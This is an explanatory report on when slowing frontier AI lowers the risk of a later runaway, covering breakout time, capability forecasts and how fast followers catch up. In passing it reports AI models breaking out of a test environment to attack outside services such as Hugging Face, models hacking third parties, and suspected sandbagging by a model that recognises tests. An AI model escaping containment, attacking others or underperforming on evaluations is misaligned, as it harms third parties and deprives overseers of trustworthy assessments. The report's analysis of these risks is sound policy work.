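# Slowing frontier AI before artificial general intelligence: when it lowers the risk of a later runaway and when it raises it

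## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A slowdown of frontier AI is any deliberate reduction in how fast developers improve the most capable AI models, and a halt is a complete stop. Proposals for a halt go back at least to 2023. They usually aim to keep AI below a dangerous threshold, which in the 2026 debate mostly means the ability to improve itself without human help. The time gained would go to safety research, defences and political decisions. How much a halt achieves depends heavily on when it happens, because other developers can match the leader's capabilities some months later.

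Suppose the company leading the field stops when it is three years of ordinary progress short of the threshold, and its nearest foreign rivals trail it by seven months. The research group Epoch AI measured that as the average gap between Chinese and American models, and *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses it as a baseline. When the halt begins, the rivals' models are about three years and seven months short of the threshold, and the models that anyone with enough chips can download are weaker still. A rival that cheats would have years of work left, and other governments would have years to notice.

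If the same company instead continues for two more years and stops one year short of the threshold, its rivals will have advanced too and will be nineteen months short. While the leader is stopped, they can keep copying its work, which is usually faster than inventing, so some will probably catch up. Several companies in at least two countries will then have models a year short of the threshold, and if one of them publishes its model, an unknown number of smaller groups will have one too. Anyone who cheats will need only a year to reach the threshold, and possibly much less, because AI does a growing share of the research on that last stretch. The time a capable group would need to get from the permitted level to the threshold is usually called breakout time. The benefit of stopping later is that everyone gets two more years of better models, and researchers get two more years of experience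 with them.

Both cases assume that a rule stops the followers at the leader's level. Without one, they continue past it, but more slowly than before because nobody is ahead of them to copy.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. The group changes every few months. In early December 2026 the newest member was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #197*. A developer has to guard a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, because anyone with a copy can run and modify the model without permission. The leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access to the models. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and can't be undone.

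Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) uses the term for models that meet or exceed human capacities, not only at economically valuable work. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fail at many things people do. People also disagree about whether AI already meets either definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some of its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of AGI's arrival. "Stop before AGI" is a poor instruction because the people who would have to follow it disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. The point at which AI can improve itself without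 human help is a better threshold, though it isn't precise either.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses two milestones with more exact definitions. An Automated Coder is an AI that fully automates software engineering at an AI company. Top-expert-dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

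Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing better AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, splits that work into software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes degrees of automation in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. At one end, companies have for years had models write code for filtering data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding what happens. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future.

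It is unclear how much the partial automation of 2026 is already speeding up AI progress. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But IFP points out that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. Both findings can be true, because METR's concerns one company's development and Epoch AI's concerns published scores across the field at a different date.

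A runaway is self-reinforcing AI progress too fast for people to oversee or stop. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement signed by employees of AI companies, warns of a serious danger that AI will improve so quickly that its makers can no longer understand or control it. But a runaway may not happen. IFP allows that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, for instance because data runs short or because skill at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, fails to carry over to messier ones.

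### How capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of capability from the leading developer to others. It runs through several channels at once:

- Open weights. A developer publishes a model, and anybody can download it, run it and train it further. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this with its Kimi K3 in July 2026.
- Distillation. A follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies part of its ability cheaply. ChinaTalk mentions a campaign that Alibaba ran against Anthropic's models, with 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.
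- Theft. Spies or insiders copy the weights, or the training secrets behind them. Stolen weights give the thief the whole model at once, where distillation gives only an imitation.
- Published methods. Researchers read papers and blog posts about techniques that worked elsewhere, and skip the experiments that failed.
- Second-hand training material. Leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments, sets of tasks on which a model trains by trial and error. Sellers often offer the same material more widely some months later, far more cheaply.
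- Staff who move. People carry know-how with them when they change employers, and talk to friends at other companies in the meantime. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as chief scientist of another company, Thinking Machines.
- Independent rediscovery. Groups with similar chips and the same scientific literature find the same thing for themselves. Nothing passes between them, so better security at the leading company does nothing to prevent it.

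Distillation and theft can bring a follower up to or near the leader's level, but no further. A follower must do its own research to pass a leader that has stopped.

### Two opposed claims about timing

Those who want to stop early argue that AI capabilities spread. Many actors will eventually hold models at whatever level a halt permits, and no rule can call back weights that are already public or stolen. If that level is just under the threshold, any of these actors could end the halt by crossing it, out of ambition, out of fear that somebody else will, or by accident. The permitted models would help with the forbidden work, since a model that can almost do AI research alone is already a very good research assistant. The AI Futures Project notes that where protection against theft and distillation is weak, time spent at lower capability levels may be worth more, because competitors then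 have less to take. Lifland, who writes for the same group, thinks that getting the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement from there.

Those who want to wait reply that an early halt would postpone AI's benefits and leave safety researchers little to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims match what its makers intend) to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks there is a great deal to learn from today's models. The AI Futures Project gives a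 related reason for slowing late: more capable AI can itself help with safety research, so an extra month is more useful at a higher level of capability. A halt also delays benefits, among which IFP lists economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. Finally, an early halt may create an overhang, a stock of chips, methods and data that builds up during the halt and speeds progress once it ends. After a long early halt, progress could be faster than it was before.

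### Why the question became practical in 2026

For three years, the argument over slowing AI was mostly among people with no power to stop anything. In July 2026, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, though they did not ask for a stop or an immediate slowdown. There were 1,171 signatories at first and more than 1,300 by IFP's later count, including senior staff at the leading companies. The signatories did not all agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but who signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want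 governments ready to slow AI progress* reprints OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's reason for going to governments: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

An example of what worried them came the same month. Unreleased OpenAI models, working together, broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also hacked third parties. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause. These short, partial stops, which each company made for its own reasons, show that a developer can stop a training run when it wants to, but they provide little evidence about whether several developers would stop together.

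In September Amodei's essay brought the idea into open discussion among company heads. He said he had changed his mind because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, and because he feared that a more capable swarm could repeat the Hugging Face attack across the whole internet within six to twelve months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He proposed three steps, starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace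 AI development*. Earlier that month the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken the opposite position, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The two governments nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After a summit in Washington, they announced another round by November and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' wording, which provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits but contains no limit on development. Before the next summit, in China in November, Bessent listed shared practices for testing advanced models among the aims of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said that the two presidents had agreed that humans must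 always take part in military decisions made with AI. That understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump continued to oppose any rule that would "control or stifle" the technology.

The companies have gone somewhat further. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait fourteen days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. He recommended sixty to ninety days as a rule for everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed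 flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic deserves some credit for doing this eleven days after listing its shares, but smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and the time gained looks slight. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is a little too low. The fourteen-day wait delays them by a median of two to four weeks, depending on the milestone, if the company keeps to it throughout. The ranges around these medians are very wide, and the group that produced them wants a much longer pause. But the group is also critical of its own ideas. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 per cent cap on the computing power that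 companies devote to making models more capable. They estimate that the cap would gain about a year if it began in January 2027, which they call most likely insufficient.

### The judgements to make

By December 2026, then, someone in government or at a company may well have to decide on a proposed slowdown. The decision breaks down into seven questions, in an order that matters because the later answers lean on the earlier ones:

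1. How far is the permitted level from the dangerous threshold, in time, for a capable group that sets out to cross it?
2. How quickly would the others catch up with a leader that stops?
3. What would build up during the halt, both in chips, methods and data and in knowledge of how to make AI safe?
4. Given those three answers, at what level of capability should development stop?
5. What signal should trigger the stop, and can the share of AI research that AI does serve as one?
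6. Which models can developers still release openly before that point?
7. What form should the slowdown take, and on what conditions should development restart?

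## Estimating how far the world is from the dangerous threshold

Breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is the time a country needs to build a nuclear weapon once it decides to. It depends on where the country starts and how skilled its engineers are. As Brundage explains in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the 2015 agreement with Iran froze the country's programme roughly where it stood and monitored it closely, so that building a bomb would take about a year.

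Shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, a proposal for an AI pause borrowed the idea. It would set the permitted level based on how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the models it may already have to gravely dangerous ones, such as AI that improves itself without human help or AI that can help someone release a new deadly virus. On this view, a rule that forbids only the dangerous models would be too weak, because a cheater could start from models just below that level.

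### Where the comparison with Iran holds

The comparison works best for materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium and a frontier model needs advanced chips, and both come from specialised supply chains that governments can watch. Chips may be easier to trace. Most centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, whereas a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about sixty a year, at $200 million to $400 million each.

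The comparison with enriching uranium fails on speed, because a stronger model speeds up research on its successor, while a stock of enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. The proposal therefore predicts that going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to the threshold will take less time than going from 60 to 80. Another difference is that Iran had no bomb in 2015, whereas companies around the world already own large numbers of poorly monitored AI chips. Brundage doubts that inspectors could keep track of the hundred largest data centres, let alone the thousand largest, or tell whether a company had quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

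Because of the speed problem, the author wants a bigger margin than Iran's, at least two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are very uncertain, and the author wants to be confident that the true margin is at least one year so that slow institutions have time to react. A three-year estimate that turns out to be one year is tolerable, but a one-year estimate that turns out to be four months is not. In September 2026, the author believed that full self-improvement was only one to two years away at the current pace.

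That belief doesn't determine the breakout time, because it is about the whole industry working openly with more chips every month. Anyone cheating on a halt would have fewer chips and would have to hide. To derive the breakout time from that belief, an evaluator needs to estimate how the speed of research depends on chips and on the models that help with it.

### A formula for the last stretch

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a simple one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the speed of progress as

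dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

where

- F is capability, on a scale that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and dF/dt is how much F rises per month;
- φ(F) is research productivity, the progress that a given amount of computing buys when the models helping with the research have capability F;
- K is all the computing power a company has, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research;
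- ε, the research elasticity, is a power that shrinks the effect of extra computing.

Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling the computing doubles the speed. He assumes that φ rises tenfold from one end of the scale to the other, that the number of chips doubles every six months, and that the company uses half of them for research. Crossing the whole scale then takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and about 3 for the second. The first quarter takes about 11 months and the last quarter about one.

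Research accelerates because, by the halfway mark, the models make it about three times as productive as at the start and the company has nearly six times as many chips. The extra chips speed up research only about 2.4 times, since their effect grows with the square root of their number. If better models gave no help and the total stayed at 18 months, the growing chip stock alone would still make the second half shorter, at about 7 months compared with 11 for the first. The lopsided split of 15 and 3 months comes from the assumption that φ rises tenfold.

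Gan calls these figures a scenario, and none of them is an estimate. He took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the square root and the tenfold rise himself. His paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same inputs, so the agreement between the two papers is not evidence for either. In *Prizes* he also tries stretches of 9 to 36 months. When the stretch is shorter than about 13 months, the part of his model that explains why companies race can no longer reproduce the research spending he assumes. Evaluators can use Gan's idea that time runs out unevenly, so that much less than half the time may be left when a model is halfway along the scale, but they need another source for the number of months.

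The formula can also help estimate who would break out. On Gan's inputs, a company at the halfway mark that keeps its research computing fixed from then on needs a little over three months to finish. A group with the same methods and a tenth of the computing needs about ten months, and one with a hundredth needs about 32. If ε were 1, a group with a tenth of the computing would take ten times as long, rather than the roughly three times given by the square root. So how well a limit on chips protects against a breakout depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured well. Under Gan's value, cuts in computing appear to have little effect. Halving the share of chips that goes to research delays the end of the stretch only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because the number of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

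The scale starts at the Automated Coder, which AI had not reached by December 2026. The dangerous threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, because an AI that improves itself needs good judgement about experiments as well as the ability to code. That leaves two distances to estimate, from today's models to the start of the scale and from there to the threshold. There is at least some evidence about the first.

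### What task lengths show

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model should complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and times people doing the tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to the chosen success rate.

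This method only works if the model fails a fair number of the tasks. By January 2026, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do. When a model fails hardly any, its curve stays above 50 per cent over the range of METR's tasks, and the horizon becomes a guess about longer tasks that nobody has tried. In May, METR called estimates above sixteen hours unreliable.

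METR responded by adding much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

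*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which are rough guesses because no person finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress. An error in the level of the trend shifts a forecast by months, while an error in its slope, or in what the tasks represent, can shift it by years.

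The weak point of this measure is how well its tasks represent other work. In the FAQ on its time-horizon page, METR acknowledges that scores drop substantially when people judge all of a model's work instead of only checking whether it passes an automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

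Figures from inside the companies are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On that evidence, the 50 per cent horizon for real work at OpenAI is a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and, after correcting for faulty tasks and tools, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

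Naam concedes that exponential growth closes gaps like these. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or eighteen months at METR's pace. His more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. But OpenAI's data look different at lower reliability. Its agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35 per cent) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23 per cent), so the task length they manage at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's pace would have nearly quadrupled it, but the data stop at eight hours, so they can't show whether that happened. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different kinds of task as the models improved.

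The relevant level of reliability depends on the threshold. A system that runs AI research with nobody checking it probably needs high reliability. A group that breaks out with a few good engineers to catch mistakes can use agents that fail half the time, so for estimating breakout time, the 50 per cent figures deserve more weight than Naam gives them.

### What capability indices and uplift add

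Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into its capabilities index. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), frontier models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's count, and 16.4 a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Together these figures imply that the horizon doubles every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. The agreement is only mildly reassuring at best, because both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers.

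The index is more useful for detecting a change of pace. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, so a distance that would have taken two years at the old pace could take anywhere from eight to eighteen months. METR thinks the index could exaggerate the improvement, because it covers easily checked tasks, or understate the future pace if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

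Neither measure shows what level corresponds to the Automated Coder. Nobody knows what time horizon it would have, or whether that horizon would be finite. For this reason the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its forecasters take the uplift minus one, assume that it doubles at a steady rate, and estimate when it will reach the level of full automation. In the group's update for the second quarter of 2026, its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave median guesses of 2 for the uplift at the time, 20 for the uplift at the Automated Coder, and five months for the doubling time. On these guesses, the uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months.

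The wait falls to about 15 months with the 3.5-month doubling time that employee surveys at Anthropic suggest. It rises to nearly four years if the uplift in mid-2026 was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as close to a lower bound. Employees probably overrate the help they get, so low guesses for uplift are worth considering. This method has a clear advantage over time horizons because people disagree less about how much uplift full automation implies.

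### What forecasters conclude

Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree by years. In November Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, his term for a runaway, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very many people. The article adds that even among people who worry about such outcomes, most think the extreme risks are a few years away.

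Other forecasts fall in between. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, though he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree more than its reputation suggests. In the same mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035, assuming nobody holds progress back.

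Older predictions were more cautious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) who in August 2025 gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so tripling its growth rate would be a marked acceleration but not necessarily a runaway. The forecasters made these predictions more than a year before METR's November findings, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would expect now.

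A second disagreement concerns what happens after full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that a runaway would follow. A runaway would require better models to supply more research labour, that labour to produce more research, and that research to yield still better models, fast enough for progress to keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of chips for experiments. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims that chips will hold research back, though they could still do so later. In Gan's terms, the question is how steeply φ rises. If it rises slowly, the last stretch is much longer than three months.

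### What tests miss in existing models

All these methods start from what today's models can do, which tests may underestimate. A test score reflects the instructions, tools and further training that the testers used, and a developer can later improve all of these without a new pretraining run. It can write better prompts, give the model software for splitting up a job and checking the parts, use more computing power on each answer, or train the model further by trial and error. Davidson and three colleagues made this case in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, reached the public only in late 2024, and there is no reason to think they were the last such discovery.

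Developers rarely find out how far a model can go, because building the next one is more profitable. Companies replace a base model after a little under a year and a flagship version of it after a few months. The last language model that researchers pushed close to its limits was probably BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which thousands of people then studied for years. Most specialists would reject the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the original training compute, could get today's best models to do 95 per cent of current AI research tasks, but nobody has the evidence to refute it. Studying trends and testing models seriously would probably reduce the uncertainty a good deal, but few people have made that effort.

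Models may also deliberately underperform on tests, which is called sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is in a test. He suspects sandbagging but offers no proof. Even so, low scores are harder to trust when a model can tell a test from real use.

A halt would make the hidden abilities of existing models matter more. If a treaty bans new training runs, thousands of capable people will have years to work on those models, and the world can get closer to the threshold without anyone breaking the rule. If an evaluator estimates the breakout time from test scores on the first day of a halt, the estimate will probably be too long by the second year.

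### What an evaluator should write down

Given all this, an honest estimate of the distance is a range. Beside it should stand the threshold the evaluator has in mind, the group that might cross it, and the models and chips that group would have. For December 2026, with AI that improves itself without human help as the threshold, the evidence supports something like this:

| Case | A company with the leader's chips, at full speed | A group with the same models and a tenth of the chips |
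|---|---|---|
| Short | under 1 year | under about 3 years |
| Middle | about 2 years | about 6 years |
| Long | more than 8 years | more than 25 years |

The short case uses the naive extrapolation of METR's findings that thezvi describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The middle case follows Clark and thezvi's remarks about the end of 2028. In the long case, the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035, an outcome to which Halstead gives a probability of one fifth. The last column multiplies the middle column by a little over three, using Gan's square-root rule, which Gan meant for a stage that AI has not yet reached. It also assumes that the group knows the leader's methods. A government that secretly kept half of the leader's chips would need only about 1.4 times as long as the leader.

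The row with the short estimate deserves the most attention, because underestimating the distance does less harm than overestimating it. If the true distance is eight years and the rule assumed one, the world gives up some benefits for a while. If it is eight months and the rule assumed three years, a cheater could finish before inspectors agreed on what they had found. An evaluator should therefore state the shortest breakout time that has, say, a one in ten chance of being true, date the estimate, and redo it when a new frontier model appears or someone finds a better way to use an old one.

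## Estimating how fast others catch up once the leader stops

The breakout times in the last section apply to a group that already has the leader's models, and few groups have them on the day of a halt. Estimates of how quickly the others will catch up usually start from the raw lead, which is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. The catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has halted, is more useful. Researchers can measure the raw lead but have to infer the catch-up time, because no leader has stopped for long enough to test it.

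### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the strongest open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the strongest closed model was not significantly better. Because scores on Epoch's capabilities index are uncertain, they refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the refits. This is a generous test, and the average lag rose to six months when they required the open model's central score to be higher.

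The size of the gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. The gap averaged 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that frontier models have been gaining. Epoch AI gives two more reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from how the private tests are run, because testers often rent Chinese models from outside hosts, who may run them badly.

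Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), was 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Its later index-based average for January 2023 to October 2025 was only three months, even though the two periods overlap.

There are more careful tests of cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was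 nearly seven months older. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. It also warns that its results don't show how open models compare on other capabilities, or whether they will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

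Newer estimates of the lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, for the successor model GLM-5.3, and of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened after July.

These lags measure how long ago leading models reached the follower's current level. They don't show how long the follower will take to reach today's top level. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which calculated this lag, makes the same distinction. A leader that stops would be at the top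 level, so the lag is only a starting point for estimating how long others would take to catch up.

Estimates of China's distance from the American frontier are vaguer. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more". In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic says the American lead is "at least several months". In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks.

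Moonshot chose those benchmarks, though. Of the 35 it published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). There is also some evidence from use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

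A raw lead of about seven months over the best Chinese groups fits most of this evidence, including Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models. A lead of four or ten months is also plausible.

American rivals are much closer, so they are the nearest followers if only one American company halts. In Epoch AI's May data, the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored roughly three to four points below OpenAI's best, or about three months of progress, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

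### Why the raw lead understates the time

A follower moves by doing its own research and by copying, and copying helps less as the gap closes. Gan turns this into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He writes the follower's speed as

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability between leader and follower, and δ is the share of that gap which diffusion closes each month. The catch-up time follows in three steps.

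1. While the leader stands still, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so dG/dt = −(a + δG).
2. If the gap on the day of the halt is G₀, then after t months it is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. The follower has caught up when G(t) = 0. Solving for t gives the catch-up time, T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ.

Nobody has measured a or δ, so Gan works backwards from the raw lead. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, it was moving at a + δG₀, and it would cover the gap at that speed in G₀/(a + δG₀) months. This is the raw lead. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion at the moment of the halt, so that s = δG₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead then leaves a formula that depends only on s:

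catch-up time / raw lead = −ln(1 − s) / s

The AI Futures Project proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months. If the lead is six months, catching up takes twice as long as the lead, which requires s to be about 80 per cent. With the same catch-up time, s would have to be 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead. These percentages are the values of s needed to make the two estimates consistent, not measurements of copying.

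In the six-month case, the gap starts at 6, measured in months of progress at the leader's old speed. Diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month, and the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's old speed. The gap is 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six, 0.7 after nine and zero after twelve, so the follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first half of the year.

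The twelve-month figure is too reassuring for judging a halt if the worry is that many groups will be within reach of a runaway. A follower two months of progress behind the leader is nearly as close to the dangerous threshold as the leader is, so half a year is the better figure. The full twelve months matter if the worry is about who is ahead.

Gan's fuller version lets the follower speed up as its models improve and its stock of chips grows. He fits it to the same six and twelve months and finds that diffusion makes up 81 per cent of initial progress. In this version, the catch-up time shrinks during a long halt that both sides observe, because chips accumulate.

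### A leader that slows without stopping

If the leader continues at a reduced speed ν, the gap G changes at a rate of ν − a − δG and drifts towards G* = (ν − a)/δ, where it stops changing. The leader therefore keeps its lead indefinitely only if ν is at least a, the speed at which the follower would move on its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually passes it.

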